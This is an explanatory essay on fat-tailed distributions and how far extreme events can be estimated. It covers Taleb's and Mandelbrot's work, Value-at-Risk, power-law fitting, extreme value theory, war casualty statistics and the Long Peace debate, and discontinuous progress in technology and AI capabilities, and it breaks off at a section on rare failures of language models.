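# Fat tails and extreme AI outcomes

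## What are fat tails, and why do Gaussian methods fail under them?

In a fat-tailed distribution, very large values are rare, but a handful of them can make up most of a total. Personal wealth is the usual example, and deaths in wars and epidemics and changes in market prices behave similarly. Much of standard statistics developed around the Gaussian or normal distribution (the bell curve), where observations cluster around an average and extreme values are so improbable that they hardly affect the average. Methods that suit the bell curve can give badly wrong results on fat-tailed data, often with no sign of a problem until a very large value occurs.

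The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because a few events, such as accidents, failures of widely used models or sudden jumps in capability, might outweigh everything else. Whether they do is an empirical question. Discussions of it tend to mix up three claims: that an event is rare, that its size follows a fat-tailed distribution, and that nobody foresaw it. Any one of these can be true without the others.

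### Thin, heavy and fat tails

The tail of a distribution is the part far from its center. Statisticians describe it with the survival function, S(x) = P(X > x), the probability that a quantity X exceeds a value x. In a thin tail, S(x) shrinks at least as fast as an exponential. The Gaussian has a thin tail that shrinks faster than any exponential. In a heavy tail, S(x) shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of X is Gaussian, and all power laws have heavy tails.

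The survival function of a power law is S(x) = L(x) · x^(−alpha), where L(x) changes so slowly that it is practically constant for large x. The exponent alpha is the tail index, and a lower alpha means a fatter tail. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, gives an invented example in which 1 person in 250 owns more than $2 million, 1 in 1,000 more than $4 million and 1 in 4,000 more than $8 million. Each doubling of the threshold divides the probability by four, so alpha is 2. This ratio is the same at every level of wealth, so there is no level above which larger fortunes can be ignored.

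The tail index, alpha, also determines whether the mean and variance are finite. The variance is infinite when alpha is 2 or below, and the mean is infinite too when alpha is 1 or below. A finite sample still yields a number for each, but if the true value is infinite, that number keeps jumping as the data accumulate.

A fat tail is a heavy tail that follows a power law or that the available data cannot distinguish from one. The second condition covers cases like the lognormal, which looks thin-tailed when its variance is low and can pass for a power law when its variance is high. Usage differs between authors. Taleb, an options trader turned professor of risk engineering, avoids the term "heavy tail" and uses "thick tail" for almost anything more extreme than the Gaussian.

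### Mediocristan and Extremistan

Taleb calls the thin-tailed world Mediocristan and the fat-tailed one Extremistan. If two randomly chosen people have a combined height of 4.1 meters, by far the most likely explanation is that each is about 2.05 meters tall. If two randomly chosen people have a combined wealth of $36 million, it is much more plausible that one has nearly all of it and the other has about $1,000 than that each has $18 million.

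A Gaussian variable lands more than three standard deviations ("3 sigma") above its mean with probability 0.00135, so two such events in a row have a probability of about 1.8 in a million. That is well over a thousand times the probability of a single 6-sigma event, which is about 1 in a billion. An extreme total in Mediocristan therefore comes from an accumulation of moderately unusual events rather than one enormous event.

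A Pareto variable follows the simplest power law. With a minimum of 1 and an alpha of 1.5, its survival function is x^(−1.5). The chance of a value above 10 is 0.032, and the chance that two independent values both exceed 10 is 0.001. The chance of a single value above 20 is 0.011, about eleven times as likely as two values above 10. Under fat tails, a disaster usually comes from one extreme event rather than several smaller ones.

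For a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions, a sum is about as likely to exceed a very high level as its largest term alone is. Actuaries have known a version of this result since the early twentieth century. Taleb calls it the catastrophe principle and concludes that insurers should never write uncapped contracts on risks with such tails, because pooling many policies no longer protects them against a single ruinous claim.

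Fat-tailed processes are calmer than Gaussian ones most of the time, which is a good part of why people misjudge them. A Gaussian variable stays within one standard deviation of its mean 68 percent of the time. Taleb puts the figure for financial markets between 75 and 95 percent.

### From cotton prices to *The Black Swan*

The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot brought the problem into economics. The standard model of prices, which goes back to Louis Bachelier, was a random walk with Gaussian steps. Mandelbrot's *The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices* (1963) applied the random walk to the logarithm of the price and replaced the Gaussian with a wider family of distributions that he called stable Paretian. A distribution is stable if sums of independent draws from it have the same shape as the draws themselves. The Gaussian is a limiting case of the family. The other members have power-law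 tails with alpha below 2, so price changes that follow them have no finite variance.

Mandelbrot (2001) recalled applying the model successfully to cotton, some other commodities, and certain securities and interest rates. Eugene Fama soon extended it to more prices. Many economists still resisted it. According to Taleb, they wrongly assumed that if the variance was infinite, the average size of a price move must also be infinite.

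Taleb presented the argument to general readers in *The Black Swan* (2007), which sold more than three million copies. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* is the technical counterpart and explains how fat tails affect ordinary statistical tools.

### What breaks, and what still works

The book's central claim concerns the law of large numbers, the theorem that a sample average approaches the true mean as observations accumulate. The theorem holds whenever the mean is finite. The trouble is speed. With a finite variance, the typical error of an average falls in proportion to the square root of the sample size, so four times the data halves the error. For a stable distribution with alpha between 1 and 2, halving the error takes 2^(alpha/(alpha−1)) times the data. That is eight times as much at an alpha of 1.5 and about 150 times as much at 1.16. Taleb calculated how many observations from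 such distributions would give an average as reliable as 30 Gaussian observations do:

| Tail index | Observations needed, symmetric distribution | Observations needed, one-tailed distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Gaussian) | 30 | 30 |
| 1.75 | 75 | 79 |
| 1.5 | 567 | 737 |
| 1.375 | 5,027 | 8,632 |
| 1.25 | 574,634 | 1.88 million |
| 1.125 | 6.09 trillion | 186 trillion |

The "80/20" pattern, in which a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the wealth, corresponds to an alpha of about 1.16. That is toward the bottom of the table, where the amount of data required is more than anyone will ever have. Even above an alpha of 2, where sums eventually look Gaussian under the central limit theorem, the middle of the distribution takes on the bell shape long before the tails do. Taleb calls the behavior of sums and averages at real sample sizes, before the theorems apply, "preasymptotics", and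 he complains throughout the book that textbooks skip it.

A related claim is that in distributions like the Pareto, the sample mean usually falls below the true mean, because a small sample is likely to lack the few large values that pull the mean up. Taleb writes that 92 percent of observations in an 80/20 Pareto distribution fall below the mean (the formula gives about 90 percent at an alpha of exactly 1.16). If the variable is a loss, a short record will usually understate the average loss.

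Extreme observations distort the standard deviation more than the average absolute deviation, because squaring gives large deviations disproportionate weight. If a million observations all equal −1 except for one that equals a million, the average absolute deviation is about 2, but the standard deviation is about 1,000. For Gaussian data, the standard deviation is only about 25 percent larger. The reliability of a variance estimate depends on the fourth powers of the deviations, and a single observation can dominate their sum. Taleb found that one observation supplied 79 percent of the sum of fourth powers in 56 years of S&P 500 data, and 94 percent in 46 years of silver prices. For Gaussian data, the expected share was under 1 percent.

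Least-squares regression, which fits a line by minimizing squared errors, has the same problem. One extreme point can greatly change the fitted line, and if a sample happens to lack such a point, the line will fit the sample well but predict new data badly. The theorem that justifies the method assumes that the errors have finite variance. Taleb argues that when the variance is infinite, R² (the share of variation that a regression explains) should be zero, yet any finite sample will produce a plausible positive value.

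Fat-tailed distributions also have no typical size for a large event. If a variable follows a Pareto distribution, its values above any threshold K also follow one, with minimum K and the same alpha, so their mean is K · alpha/(alpha−1). At an alpha of 1.5, losses above $1 million average $3 million, and losses above $1 billion average $3 billion. Under a Gaussian, values more than 4 standard deviations above the mean are on average only slightly beyond 4. Taleb therefore objects to building a levee only as high as the worst flood on record, because that flood was higher than any before it, and under fat tails the next record may exceed it by a wide margin.

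The book also describes a way to estimate the mean under fat tails. The mean of a Pareto variable with minimum L is L · alpha/(alpha−1), so an analyst can estimate alpha first and derive the mean from it. This works better than averaging the data because the usual estimator of alpha uses only the logarithms of the data, and the logarithm of a Pareto variable has a thin, exponential tail. The resulting mean also accounts for extreme values that have not yet occurred. Taleb and Pasquale Cirillo applied this approach to war casualties and obtained means between 3.3 and 3.8 times the sample averages, depending on the threshold they chose.

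Estimating the mean from alpha becomes unreliable as alpha approaches 1, because small errors in alpha produce large errors in the mean. The mean is 3 times the minimum when alpha is 1.5, 6 times when it is 1.2, and 11 times when it is 1.1. The method also assumes that the tail follows a power law, which may be impossible to establish from a short record.

### Value-at-Risk

The best-known practical case comes from banking. Value-at-Risk (VaR) summarizes a portfolio's risk in one number. Jorion (1996), in *Risk2*, defined it as the expected worst loss over a given horizon at a given confidence level. If a bank's one-day VaR at 99 percent is $10 million, the bank should lose more than that on only one day in a hundred. From the end of 1997, regulators let commercial banks use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital to hold against market risk.

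A 99 percent value at risk (VaR) marks where the worst 1 percent of days begins, but it doesn't measure how bad those days are. This omission matters little if losses are Gaussian, because the average loss beyond the VaR is only about 15 percent larger than the VaR itself. If losses have a power-law tail with an alpha of 1.5, the average loss beyond it is three times the VaR. Two banks could therefore report the same VaR of $10 million, while one loses an average of about $11.5 million on its worst 1 percent of days and the other loses $30 million. Expected shortfall measures this average loss, but it has to be estimated from the most extreme losses, which are the scarcest observations.

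In a 1996 interview with Derivatives Strategy, *The World According to Nassim Taleb*, Taleb called VaR "charlatanism" because it was supposed to estimate the probabilities of rare events, which he thought impossible. When the interviewer objected that an imperfect measure is better than none, Taleb replied that a pilot with a faulty altimeter will crash, while a pilot with no altimeter will look out of the window. A bank that trusts its VaR will take larger positions than it would without it, and its traders will look for positions whose risk the model does not capture.

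Philippe Jorion, a finance professor and a leading advocate of VaR, defended it. His paper *Risk2* examines the sampling error in VaR estimates and still concludes that VaR is "an indispensable tool." Taleb (1997), in *Against Value-at-Risk*, acknowledged that the two agreed on many core points but said they reached different conclusions. Jorion wanted to supplement VaR with other methods, while Taleb wanted to suspend it. Jorion held that daily volatility can be measured much more precisely than daily returns, and Taleb replied that volatility is itself very unstable. Taleb also rejected the claim that VaR would have prevented the losses at Orange County and Procter & Gamble, arguing that both had simply borrowed too much, which basic arithmetic could have revealed. He wanted risk managers to list crisis scenarios and the loss in each, without attaching probabilities until they understood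 large deviations better.

Some of this criticism applies only to VaR computed with a Gaussian distribution. Taleb cited market moves of 7 to 30 standard deviations as proof that the models were wrong. They were, but a bank can compute the same measure with a fatter-tailed distribution. Taleb replied that fattening the tails after each crisis is "dangerously naive" because people adapt and the next crisis takes a different form. For example, the 1987 stock market crash set off a sharp rally in bonds, and traders who expected a repeat in 1989, including Taleb, were caught off guard. This is a serious objection to any model fitted to past crises, but a weaker argument for having no number at all. The mathematics of fat tails can't show whether a flawed number makes bankers more reckless than no number would, because that depends on how bankers behave.

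The point about model error is better supported. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, at least two of its partners, by Taleb's account, excused the loss as a "10-sigma" event. Such an event has a probability of about 1 in 10^23 under a Gaussian distribution, and about 1 in 200 under a power law of the same scale with an alpha of 2. By Bayes' rule, an observer who began 99.9 percent sure that the Gaussian was right should now give it a probability of about 2 in 10^18. The calculation allows only two candidate distributions, but the conclusion hardly depends on that. Anyone who reports a 10-sigma event has almost certainly used the wrong model. However, a long calm stretch cannot show that a tail is thin, because fat-tailed processes produce long calm stretches too.

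The argument resumed after the 2008 financial crisis. In a press article excerpted in Crossing Wall Street's *The Strange Death of Risk Management*, Taleb called VaR worse than useless because it did not measure the worst 1 percent of outcomes. Most of the risk experts the journalist interviewed still defended it, and one blamed managers for taking on too much leverage.

### The statisticians' objections

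When *The Black Swan* appeared, *The American Statistician* published several responses with a reply from Taleb; the University of St Andrews' *Reviews of Taleb's Black Swan* reprints extracts. None of the critics disputed the book's main premise. Robert Lund agreed that the extremes of a distribution often matter more than its mean, but found the book reckless and given to "grandiose overstatements." He also questioned its story about a casino whose largest losses had nothing to do with gambling, including one that followed the kidnapping of the owner's daughter. Lund pointed out that a model of gambling losses isn't meant to cover kidnappings, so leaving them out is not a failure of statistics.

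Peter Westfall and Joseph Hilbe, the journal's editors, recommended the book more for its ideas than for its accuracy, and accused Taleb of judging all statisticians by a small and biased sample. Aaron Brown, a friend of Taleb's, wrote that it contained "little that is new to the profession" and showed ignorance of entire subfields. Brown thought Taleb was "maybe 20 percent wrong," and that his errors concerned matters central to statistical practice.

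Taleb replied that the book criticized statistics only in a narrow but important set of circumstances, where the result depends on the size of an outlier. He said statistics had worked extremely well for measurement error, gambling and thermodynamics, and also for psychology experiments, where an outlier counts as one observation regardless of its size.

The critics have a good case on novelty. Mandelbrot's work was more than forty years old by then, and extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that models maxima and values above high thresholds, already had textbooks, several of which Taleb recommends in his later book. Taleb answers that knowing about fat tails has not changed what people do. In the prologue to *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, he complains about professors who say there is nothing new in the subject just after presenting an analysis built on variance. The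 S&P 500 and silver figures give some support to this complaint about practice.

The charge of overstatement is also correct. The table above contradicts Taleb's claim, in *Doing Statistics Under Fat Tails*, that the sample mean cannot properly estimate the mean of any fat-tailed distribution. At an alpha of 1.75, the sample mean needs 75 to 79 observations to match 30 Gaussian ones, which is only an inconvenience. The warnings apply fully to very fat tails, with alpha near 1, and weaken quickly as alpha rises. How much they matter in a particular case therefore depends on the value of alpha, which the label "fat-tailed" does not specify.

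### Black Swans

Taleb defines a Black Swan as an event with large consequences that lies outside what a particular observer could expect or model. He rejects the use of the term as another name for a fat-tailed event, which is how readers often treat it. Whether an event is a Black Swan depends on the observer. The slaughter of a turkey is one for the turkey but not for the butcher, and the attacks of September 11 were one for the victims but not for the people who planned them. Taleb therefore thinks an objective probability model of Black Swans is impossible and would in any case defeat the purpose of the idea. The economist Paul Davidson read the concept similarly and equated it with Frank Knight's notion of uncertainty that comes from the limits of what people know.

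Taleb calls a large, rare event a Grey Swan if it is consistent with a known distribution. The same market crash can be a Grey Swan to an analyst who uses a power law and a Black Swan to one who uses a Gaussian. Surprises matter more in fat-tailed domains, where an event that nobody thought of may be larger than all previous events combined. In a thin-tailed domain, an unforeseen event is seldom large enough to change the total much.

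## How far can a tail be estimated from a short record?

An analyst has to estimate the tail index, alpha, from a record that always has the least data on the largest events, which matter most. A century of data may hold thousands of small events and only two or three of the largest. Good statistical methods exist for this problem, but they assume the tail has a certain shape that does not change.

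### Straight lines on a log-log plot

If S(x) = C · x^(−alpha), then log S(x) = log C − alpha · log x, so a power law appears as a straight line with slope −alpha on logarithmic axes. Since Vilfredo Pareto's work on wealth in the 1890s, researchers in many fields have taken a roughly straight line as evidence of a power law and estimated alpha from its slope.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) showed in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* that neither step is reliable. They drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, and all three samples looked roughly straight on a log-log plot, even though the exponential has a thin tail. They also generated 10,000 values from a power law with an alpha of 1.5 and fitted a least-squares line to the histogram. The slope implied an alpha of 0.39 or 0.19, depending on the bin widths, and the error bars did not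 reveal the problem. (The paper reports the exponent of the probability density, which is one more than the tail index.) A line fitted to the survival function did much better on the same data. A high R² does not show that data follow a power law, because a straight line can explain most of the variance in data that do not.

### Fitting and testing a power law

Clauset and colleagues recommend first choosing a threshold, x_min, because few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range. The analyst tries different thresholds, fits a power law to the data above each one, and measures the largest gap between the fitted and observed distributions, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. The analyst then chooses the threshold with the smallest distance. A threshold that is too low includes data that do not follow the power law, and one that is too high discards usable observations.

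For a given threshold, the method of maximum likelihood picks the alpha that makes the observed data most probable. With n observations x_1 to x_n above the threshold, the estimate is

alpha = n / [ln(x_1/x_min) + ln(x_2/x_min) + … + ln(x_n/x_min)]

The standard error of the estimate of alpha is about alpha/√n, or 14 percent of alpha with 50 observations and 3 percent with 1,000. An error of 14 percent hardly matters if alpha is 4, but if alpha is 1.1 it leaves open whether the mean is finite.

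A power law can be fitted to any data set, so the analyst still has to check whether the fit is good. They generate a few thousand artificial data sets that follow the fitted power law above the threshold and resemble the real data below it. They then fit a new power law to each and count how many lie further from their own power law than the real data do from theirs. If 10 percent or fewer do, they reject the power law. Passing this test means little in a small sample, because lognormal and exponential data with 100 observations or fewer typically passed too.

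The last step compares the power law with its rivals by the likelihood each gives to the data, along with a test of whether the difference could be due to chance. Clauset and colleagues applied the whole procedure to 24 data sets that other researchers had described as power laws:

| Support for a power law | Data sets |
|---|---|
| Good | Word frequencies in *Moby Dick* |
| Moderate (rivals also plausible) | Bird sightings, blackouts, book sales, city populations, religions, wars, citations, papers per mathematician, protein interactions, terrorist attacks |
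| Only with an exponential cutoff at the top | Forest fires, solar flares, earthquakes, surnames, web hits, web links, internet connections, phone calls, email address books, species per genus |
| None | Sizes of web downloads, wealth of the richest Americans, metabolic network |

A pure power law passed the simulation test in 17 cases and failed in seven. The failures included earthquakes, forest fires and the fortunes of the 400 richest Americans, all textbook examples of fat tails. In nearly every case, though, the exponential fitted much worse than the power law, so the evidence for heavy tails was strong even though the evidence for exact power laws was mostly weak. In the cutoff cases, the largest events were rarer than a power law fitted to the smaller ones would predict, which matters for anyone worried about catastrophes.

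### Power law or lognormal

The lognormal was the hardest alternative to the power law to rule out. Clauset and colleagues could do so only for web downloads, because a lognormal with a large variance can look like a power law on a log-log plot. If ln x has mean mu and standard deviation sigma, the slope of the density on that plot is −1 − (ln x − mu)/sigma². The curve steepens continuously, but when sigma is 4, the slope changes by only 0.14 for each tenfold increase in x, so a sample covering three or four powers of ten would look straight.

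The choice between a lognormal and a power law matters once the analyst extrapolates. In both a lognormal with a sigma of 3 and a power law with an alpha of 1, values above 10,000 times the median are about a tenth as likely as values above 1,000 times the median. If the two curves match over that range, the power law gives about five times the lognormal's probability of exceeding a million times the median, and almost thirty times its probability of exceeding ten million times the median. The lognormal's mean is about 90 times its median, while the power law's mean is infinite.

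Knowing how a quantity grows might reveal the shape of its tail when there is too little data to estimate it. *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions* (Mitzenmacher, 2001) surveys the main mechanisms. One is preferential attachment, in which things that are already large attract more growth. Suppose each new web page links to one existing page, chosen at random with probability p and otherwise in proportion to the links each page has already received. The number of links a page receives then follows a power law with an alpha of 1/(1 − p). Udny Yule used a similar argument in 1925 to explain why a few plant genera contain so many species.

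Multiplicative growth leads to a lognormal distribution. If a quantity changes by a random percentage at each step, its logarithm is a sum of random terms, which approaches a Gaussian by the central limit theorem. A small change in the rules can produce a power law instead. Lecture slides from the University of Ioannina give the example of an income that doubles with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3 at each step. Incomes become lognormal under these rules, but if they cannot fall below a minimum, they settle into a power law, with an alpha of 1 for these probabilities. Since at least the 1950s, economists have argued over which distribution fits incomes. Knowing how a quantity grows can help an analyst choose between the two, but only if the analyst also knows details such as whether there is a minimum.

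### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory avoids having to identify the whole distribution. Its founding result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, does for maxima what the central limit theorem does for sums. Take the largest of n independent draws from one distribution, shift and rescale it, and let n grow. If the result settles into a stable shape at all, its cumulative distribution is exp(−(1 + xi·x)^(−1/xi)), where the parameter xi determines which of three types it belongs to:

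| Type | xi | Tail of the original distribution | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 0 | Thin, or heavy but lighter than any power law | Gaussian, exponential, lognormal |
| Fréchet | Above 0 | Power law with alpha = 1/xi | Pareto |
| Weibull | Below 0 | Ends at a finite maximum | Uniform |

Working only with maxima wastes data, because the second-worst flood of a bad year may be larger than the worst flood of most others. The peaks-over-threshold method uses every value above a high threshold u. By the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, the excess above u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution for a wide class of original distributions. The probability that a value already above u exceeds it by more than w is then

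(1 + xi·w/sigma)^(−1/xi)

where sigma now sets the scale of the excesses. The mean is infinite if xi is 1 or more. Raising the threshold should change sigma but not xi, which gives the analyst a rough check on the fit. Hydrologists use the method for floods, insurers for large claims and, more recently, researchers for rare failures of language models.

The theorems describe a limit that real thresholds may fall well short of. The xi estimated from lognormal data should eventually reach zero, but it approaches zero so slowly that an ordinary sample gives a positive value and looks like a power law. In its basic form, the theory also requires independent observations. Most importantly, it requires past and future events to come from the same process, which fitting past data cannot establish. A flood record from before a dam was built may fit a generalized Pareto distribution closely and still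 be a poor guide to floods after it.

The physicist Didier Sornette argues that even within one record, the largest events may have a different origin from the rest. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009) calls such outliers dragon kings and gives examples from six fields, including earthquakes, epileptic seizures and financial losses. Sornette associates them with tipping points, where a system begins to amplify its own movements, and thinks warning signs can reveal them in advance. His later *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) cites his group's warnings before the 2006 peak in US house prices and before Chinese stock market corrections. If dragon kings are common, a tail fitted to smaller events will understate the largest ones.

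### War deaths and the Long Peace

The sizes of wars are a good test case because the record is long and the answer matters a great deal. In the 1940s, the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that war deaths follow a power law and that wars break out at random at a constant average rate. If Richardson was right, any apparent trend toward peace is due to chance.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence of many kinds has declined. One chapter covers the Long Peace, historian John Gaddis's name for the period since 1945, in which great powers and developed states have almost stopped fighting one another. Taleb responded with an essay, "The Long Peace is a Statistical Illusion."

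Pinker replied in *Fooled by Belligerence* that the Long Peace was a fact about the past, not a forecast. He pointed out that the book discusses randomness and thick tails at length and repeatedly denies that major violence has become impossible. He also listed changes that death counts don't capture: territorial conquest has nearly vanished, conscription and military spending as a share of GDP have fallen, and developed states no longer plan for war with each other. Scholars had noticed many of these changes more than thirty years earlier, so Pinker had not picked them to explain a peace that was due to luck. He added that war could have become less likely even as the worst possible war became more destructive.

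In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) collected 565 conflicts from the years 1 to 2015 with more than 3,000 casualties each. They scaled the casualties to today's world population and fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the conflicts above a threshold of 145,000 casualties. They estimated xi at about 1.6, or an alpha of about 0.63, which implies an infinite mean. The result held up well against errors in the historical sources. When they resampled the data 100,000 times, xi fell to 1 or below in fewer than 0.5 percent of the samples.

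But the mean cannot really be infinite, because no war can kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb dealt with this by transforming the data before fitting. With a lower threshold L and a cap H of 7.2 billion, they replaced each death toll Y by

L − H · ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

The transformation leaves the tolls of ordinary wars almost unchanged. A toll of 73 million becomes 73.4 million, but 7.1 billion becomes about 31 billion, and a toll equal to the cap becomes infinite. The transformed variable has no upper limit, so a fat tail can be fitted to it and the result converted back into a finite mean. This shadow mean was 36.9 million deaths for conflicts above the threshold, about twice the sample average of 17.7 million. Other thresholds gave ratios of shadow mean to sample average from 1.85 to 2.88, lower than the 3.3 to 3.8 in Taleb's later book.

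The method handles the cap well, but under the fitted formula, more than half of the shadow mean comes from wars that would kill a larger share of humanity than any on record. The deadliest in the data, China's Three Kingdoms wars, killed about 19 percent of humanity. The estimate is accurate only if the same curve continues from there to extinction.

Cirillo and Taleb found that conflicts with at least 5 million casualties had occurred 93 years apart on average, or 35 years apart after scaling to today's population. If such wars arrive at random, the probability of sixty years without one is about 52 percent at the first rate and 18 percent at the second. Neither is low enough to show that anything changed. The paper's abstract presents this as evidence against the Long Peace, but the body more cautiously describes the data as "not in favor (nor against) a structural change in violence."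 The data also cover conflicts of every kind across the world, whereas Pinker's Long Peace concerns a small group of powerful and rich states, so the failure to find a trend in the data does not refute his claim.

In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) asked how long the relative peace after 1940 would have to last to count as a trend. The paper restates results first published in 2018 on the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The 51 wars with more than 7,061 battle deaths fitted a power law with an alpha of 0.53. Wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths, the largest quarter, began every 6.2 years on average before 1940 and every 12.8 years afterward. But when Clauset simulated histories in which the underlying process never changes, about 62 percent contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. If large wars continued at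 the postwar rate, it would take about another 100 years to distinguish that lower rate statistically from luck.

This estimate reflects the weakness of the test at least as much as it supports the conclusion often drawn from it, that the peace is an illusion. Even if large wars continue at half their former rate, as the projection assumes, the test needs more than a century and a half from 1940 to detect the change. Clauset accepts that a modest change may have occurred and rules out only a dramatic one. In the Nautilus interview *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he gave a range of 100 to 140 years and said that a model with information on who was fighting and why might shorten it. Pinker's evidence on conquest and conscription is information of that kind.

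Other tests have found a change. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, searched for dates at which the distribution of war sizes shifted, without assuming when a shift might occur. Using data that included civil wars, they found breaks at around 1910 and 1950. Capping the death tolls at world population, as Cirillo and Taleb suggested, usually made no difference. Breaks at those dates show that the era of the world wars was exceptionally violent, but they don't show that the years since 1950 have been safer than the nineteenth century. *Pi-Change* (2026) reports similar breaks, at 1913 and 1946, but its algorithm favored dates near the start of each world war, so it adds little independent support.

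To study how wars become so deadly, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, divided each year's battle deaths by the previous year's. In civil wars since 1946, a tenfold or even hundredfold rise was about as likely as an equally large fall. Very large civil wars tended to die down, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating, which could explain why the worst of them have been so much deadlier. This method also gets more data from a short record, since 188 civil wars supplied 1,415 yearly changes. The data on wars between states are still thin, with only 97 changes from 18 conflicts.

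### What a run without catastrophe can show

Suppose catastrophes occur at random at a constant rate of r per year. The probability of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT), which drops below 5 percent when r is above about 3/T. There has been no war on the scale of the Second World War in the 81 years since 1945, so such wars are unlikely to occur more often than once every 27 years on average. The record is also compatible with Clauset's estimate of one every 161 years, which gives a 60 percent chance of seeing none in 81 years.

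A quiet record slightly favors lower rates. If such wars had become ten times rarer than Clauset's estimate, the chance of 81 quiet years would be 95 percent instead of 60 percent. Someone who began with even odds between the two rates should now put about 61 percent on the lower one. If events arrive at random at a constant rate, the risk next year is the same however long the peace has lasted, so the quiet years do not mean that a catastrophe is overdue.

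A record without catastrophes is even weaker evidence of how large one would be. Two kinds of disaster that each happen once in 161 years on average are equally likely to be absent for 81 years, even if one kills 20 million people and the other kills 2 billion. Researchers have to estimate size from smaller events of the same kind or from knowledge of the mechanism, and both are useful only if the process that produced the smaller events would also produce the large one.

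## What do the data show about tails in AI?

Data on AI cover only a few years, whereas records of wars go back centuries. Most of the AI data measure how suddenly capabilities improve or how often models misbehave, rather than how much harm results.

### Jumps in capability

A sudden jump in what AI can do might leave developers and governments no time to prepare. The research group AI Impacts searched the history of other technologies for such jumps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), and measured their size in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a metric has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If an invention now takes it to 800, the metric has made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

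*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarized results for 37 trends. Ten events clearly put a metric more than a century ahead of its earlier trend, and five put a metric 10 to 100 years ahead. Another 48 events departed from a trend by at least ten years, but the trend was too unclear for Grace to be confident about them. The first nuclear weapons, which are among the ten, were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Over about a thousand years before that, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful.

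AI Impacts picked these trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, and it describes its results as a loose upper bound on how often technologies jump. About a third of the trends had at least one clear jump of a century or more. Even in this sample, such jumps accounted for only 14 percent of a trend's total progress on average, or 38 percent in the trends that had one.

Nobody can fit a meaningful tail to the sizes of the jumps either. Each size is a number of years, calculated by dividing the improvement by the earlier rate of progress, so a rate near zero gives an enormous number. If rates very close to zero are about as common as slightly higher ones, the sizes have a power-law tail with an alpha of 1, even if the improvements are thin-tailed.

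The size of a jump also depends on which trend the analyst assumes. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace compared it with British warships, which have a long record, and found it about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the growth in warship size was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date, here the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

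A large jump can be predictable. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, put the speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic about 500 years ahead of the previous trend. An unpowered missile has to travel extremely fast to cover that distance, and rockets had been improving faster than planes. Grace points out that someone who followed both trends could have predicted the jump.

Two of the trends concern AI, and neither contains a discontinuity of more than ten years. One tracks the accuracy of image recognition up to 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won the main competition, and the other tracks the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. However, measuring jumps in years of progress makes large ones almost impossible in a field that moves this fast. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks AI agents can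 complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. On that trend, a sudden tenfold jump would count as only 13 months of progress, and a ten-year discontinuity would require a billionfold jump.

### A thousand years or fifteen

A mathematical result from 2026 shows how much the choice of trend can matter. The number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as a power of n, and the exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power that any method can approach. The schoolbook method gives 3. Volker Strassen lowered this to 2.8074 in 1969, and Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd lowered it to 2.3755 in 1990. Progress then almost stopped, and by 2024 the record was 2.371339. The computer scientist François Le Gall told Quanta Magazine, in *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024), that the improvements since 1987 had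 been "small and … extremely difficult to obtain."

Then OpenAI published machine-generated proofs that lowered the bound first to 2.258 and soon afterward to 9/4, or 2.25. Outside researchers have since proved the 9/4 bound in other ways. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an explicit construction, which OpenAI's argument lacked, and Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, extended the result to every number system in which division works. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that OpenAI released a preprint in November in which it claims that the exponent is exactly 9/4, supported by a partial machine-checked proof. If the proof holds, no method can lower the figure further.

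From 1990 to 2024, the exponent fell by about 0.00012 a year. At that rate, the drop from 2.371339 to 2.25 equals about 1,000 years of progress. From 1969 to 2024, the exponent fell by about 0.0079 a year, which makes the same drop equal to about 15 years of progress, or a discontinuity of 13 years after subtracting the two years since 2024. A tiny improvement to 2.371177 earlier in 2026 hardly affects either figure. The slower rate is probably the fairer basis, because anyone making a forecast in 2025 would have seen more than three decades of almost no progress. However, there are too few records for a statistical test to settle which rate to use.

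A jump of a thousand years may also have little practical effect. The exponent describes how the number of arithmetic operations increases as matrices grow without limit, not how fast a computer multiplies matrices of ordinary size. Similarly, AI Impacts found no clear evidence that the first nuclear weapons were more cost-effective than earlier explosives, despite the huge jump in power per kilogram.

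### Rare failures of language models

In machine learning, "long tail" usually refers to the many different situations that a system rarely encounters in training, such as a stop sign half covered in snow. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks and three coauthors, made handling such situations a research priority and borrowed Taleb's term "Black Swan." "Long tail" in this sense refers to how rare the situations are, not how much harm they cause.

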